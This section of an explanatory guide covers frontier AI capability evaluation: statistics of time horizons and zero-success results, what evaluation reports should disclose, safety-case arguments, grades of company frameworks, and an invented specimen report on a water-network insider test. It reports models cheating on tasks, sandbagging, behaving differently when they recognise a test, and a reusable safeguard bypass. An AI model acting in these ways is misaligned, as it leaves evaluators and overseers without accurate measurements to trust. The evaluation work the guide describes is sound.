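Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *k* is 1, a model with a 13-hour horizon has a 62% chance of completing an 8-hour task, and one with a 6-hour horizon has a 43% chance.

A 6-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't cover every 6-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people who set the times knew no more about the background than a new employee would.

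The longest time horizons are the least reliable, and METR doesn't trust measurements above 16 hours with its current tasks. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why its three estimates for the model were so far apart.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for tracking progress, but it can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task without cheating. Evaluators can find out by closing the shortcut and running the task again. If there is no time for that, they should report two scores, one counting cheating as failure and one counting it as success. They should also publish their instructions, since METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

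### What a score of zero supports

Suppose the checks find nothing wrong and the model has failed all of *n* independent attempts. The highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance of *n* straight failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate |
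|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who could try 50 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes 299 attempts with no success, which would cost about $50,000 at $168 per run, the cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

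The limit applies only to the harness and budget used in the test. A better harness could raise the success rate to any level, and the formula doesn't account for that. Grading mistakes also weaken the result. If the grader misses one success in five, the limit for 100 attempts rises from 3% to 3.7%.

Repeated attempts on the same task are often not independent. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a model makes ten attempts on each of ten simulated networks, the evaluator has evidence about only ten networks, despite the 100 attempts. Even if every attempt fails, the model could still be able to break into up to 26% of similar networks.

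*What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED guidance written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the interval for its score runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

### What a report must contain

A reader can't apply any of these checks to a bare score. OpenAI, NAAIMES and the Canadian institute each describe what evaluators should disclose or record:

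| Item | OpenAI | NAAIMES | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim under test: capability, comparison or safeguards | The objective, and a precise definition of what the test measures | The question, and the context of use the result applies to |
| Tasks | Enough detail to show which skills they test | What each benchmark measures and how well | Type, language, date, and whether the tasks are public |
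| System | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Model version, provider, settings, safeguards and version of the test code | Model version, settings and prompts |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost and, where relevant, cost per success | Reasoning effort and number of trials | No separate item |
| Elicitation | Harness choices, and how close the test comes to the claim | Every setting tried or discarded, with reasons | The method and the reasons for it |
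| Validity | How evaluators looked for distortions, and how confirmed cases changed the score | Cheating, signs of test awareness, and human checks of AI graders | Human checks of automatic grading, and known sources of error |
| Uncertainty | No separate item | Standard errors or intervals | Confidence intervals |
| Conflicts of interest | No separate item | No separate item | The evaluator's relationship with the developer |

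OpenAI's list is the most useful of the three for the insider test because it covers agents, harnesses and budgets in detail. NAAIMES excludes agent tests and the interpretation of results, although many of its practices carry over. UK AISI says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

OpenAI's list also leaves out conflicts of interest, which is an awkward gap because OpenAI wrote the list for people who test its own models. An evaluator should say who paid for the work, who could delay or block publication and what the developer changed. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions two more specialised standards. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and STREAM covers what companies should share about their evaluations, so far mainly those on chemical and biological weapons.

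Some details are too dangerous to publish. The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. For the insider test, the public report could describe the type of network and the kinds of obstacles in it. The developer and the national cybersecurity authority could receive the full transcripts, including any working attack.

Reports also need an expiry condition. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors list the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For example, a result from a closed product might expire when the developer updates the model, offers fine-tuning or publishes the weights.

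### Recording internal evidence

Evidence from inside a model can make a report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. In some conditions, the auditor model also received evidence about how another small model had processed the passage, including sparse-autoencoder features and logit-lens results. As a control, Yoo sometimes supplied evidence from the wrong passage without telling the auditor.

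The reports cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence (an average of 9.7 citations versus 10.1). In 39 of the 60 control reports, reviewers rated the conclusions mostly correct but the use of evidence seriously flawed. The auditor could get the answer from the passage itself and then cite irrelevant evidence for that answer. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak, even though every piece came with caveats.

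Yoo studied small models and policy texts, not capability tests, and did not test whether human auditors make the same mistake. But an evaluator can easily copy the control by swapping in internal evidence from a different run and asking a colleague to write the conclusion again. If the conclusion stays the same, the internal evidence contributed nothing to it.

For each piece of internal evidence, a report should record:

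- the tool, the layer and tokens it examined, and the data used to train it
- the behaviour it is meant to explain, such as stopping early
- the result of a control, such as a probe trained on shuffled labels
- the effect of changing that part of the model, or a statement that nobody tried
- the verdict with and without this evidence

### From a result to a decision

Even a complete report doesn't explain why its result should permit a release. Other industries use a **safety case** for this, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965, and its engineers keep a safety case up to date for the whole life of a system.

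*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of GovAI and the UK institute, sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to create an unacceptable risk. The paper calls this an **inability argument** because it relies on what the model can't do even without safeguards. The main claim depends on several narrower ones, and the template lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence.

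| Sub-claim | Evidence | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the easiest routes to serious harm by known kinds of attack | Threat models from experts, with outside review | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| New kinds of attack will not cause unacceptable harm | Monitoring after release, and plans to revise the case and withdraw the model | Harm may come too fast, or the developer may be reluctant to withdraw a product |
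| The proxy tasks and their pass marks represent the real threat | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert judgement | The developer may choose tasks its model does badly on; skills may combine in unexpected ways |
| The model scored below the pass mark | Test results and an independent review | Errors in running or interpreting the test |
| The evaluators drew out enough of the model's ability | Records of prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning, and monitoring of public leaderboards | Attackers may have better data or unpublished techniques |
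| The model was not sandbagging | Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | The demonstrations may suit the model badly, or the training may not carry over to new tasks |

In the example, the threat is that the model lets a technical non-expert find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The developer first measures how well non-experts and apprentices do on a set of hacking challenges. If non-experts using the model perform below the apprentice level in every test set-up, and the other sub-claims hold, the argument succeeds for that threat.

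Developers should treat two parts of the template with more caution in 2026. In November 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag, but a month later Apollo Research reported that some of them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had underperformed on purpose in its tests. The template also assumes that a model which can't enable the easiest attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. But models' abilities are uneven, and the biology studies suggest that help which is useless to a novice may be valuable to an expert. A developer should therefore also test at least one scenario with an expert attacker.

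The template treats each sub-claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning each one a probability. If a developer is 95% confident in each of the six sub-claims above and they are independent, it can be only 74% confident that all six hold. At 90% each, the figure is 53%. If a sub-claim fails, the developer can no longer use the argument to show that the model is safe, but this doesn't mean the model is dangerous.

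### After a model crosses the threshold

Once a model passes the threshold, the inability argument no longer holds, however many other tests the model fails. OpenAI is in this position with its two Astra models, which it rates Critical for hacking. Goemans and colleagues name two other arguments a developer can make. A **control argument** is that safeguards prevent the harm even though the model is capable of it. A **trustworthiness argument** is that the model would consistently behave well even if it could do harm.

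For the insider, the developer would mostly need a control argument. Suppose the model succeeds in 20% of attempts and safeguards block 99% of them. An attacker then has a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, and an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But this assumes the safeguards work independently on each attempt. If the attacker finds a reusable way around them, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.5, the success rate returns to 20%, and the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 89%. The developer therefore has to test for reusable bypasses and show that it would notice and suspend the attacker in time. It can also restrict the most dangerous functions to vetted users.

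A model's trustworthiness matters more when the concern is the model acting on its own. The evidence for it comes from tests of what the model tends to do, and these are hard to interpret when the model recognises that it is being tested. Neither trustworthiness nor safeguards help much against someone who has the weights, since that person can retrain the model and remove the safeguards.

### How outsiders graded the companies' frameworks

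Company frameworks set out how developers plan to make these decisions. In December 2025 the risk-management organisation SaferAI graded 12 of them on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One criterion was how well a company gave reasons to believe its elicitation was comprehensive. OpenAI received 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%.

Companies did relatively well on elicitation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a lot by adopting practices already in use elsewhere.

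The frameworks were weakest on what happens after a model crosses a threshold. None set a measurable standard that a control argument would have to meet for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for bypasses. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. All 12 companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol is a later example of the same problem, although OpenAI didn't use that right to change them.

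SaferAI graded written commitments, so a company may test its models better or worse than its score would lead readers to expect. It also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in revisions without a clear justification. Anthropic has since revised its policy several times and OpenAI has announced a revision, so readers should check the current text before relying on a score.

### A specimen report

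The following report applies this advice to the insider example. The model, called Heron 3, and all the results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Whether to allow general release of Heron 3 in one jurisdiction for the next year |
| **Threat** | An employee uses the model to interrupt a water supplier's service |
| **Actor** | A software developer at the supplier, acting alone, with no security training, up to $50,000 and up to six months |
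| **Task** | Starting from the developer's computer, reach the machines that control the pumps without setting off an alarm. The evaluators set the threshold at 10% of attempts before testing. |
| **Context** | A version that doesn't refuse; a harness with compaction, tuned on other networks; ordinary security software; no internet access; $60 per attempt; ten attempts on each of 20 private networks |
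| **Checks** | A script solved all 20 networks by the intended route. A program did the scoring. The model refused no attempts. Reviewers disqualified 10 of 26 apparent successes because the model had used a password left by an earlier run. They deleted the password and repeated those attempts, and all ten failed. |
| **Result** | 16 successes in 200 attempts, or 8% (95% interval 3–13%, allowing for differences between networks), on 8 of the 20 networks |
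| **Internal evidence** | A probe for "this is a test" flagged 120 runs, although only 20 reasoning traces mentioned a test. Its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.68 for prompt length alone. Steering towards "ordinary use" raised success to 44 of 200 attempts, or 22% (interval 14–30%). A random direction gave 17 of 200. Answers to unrelated questions didn't change. |
| **Limits** | No security staff watched the network. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so 22% is a lower bound. The test doesn't measure whether the model would attack unprompted, or how much it would help an expert. |
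| **Interests and disclosure** | The developer paid for the test and checked the report for confidential information, but could not change its conclusions. The developer and the national cybersecurity authority received the full transcripts. |
| **Verdict** | Heron 3 exceeds the threshold. Without the internal evidence, the best estimate would have been below it, but the interval would still have included 10%. The developer can't rely on an inability argument for this threat. The evaluators advise against general release until a test shows that the safeguards withstand this actor's full budget. |
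| **Expiry** | Six months, or earlier if the developer updates the model, allows fine-tuning or publishes the weights |
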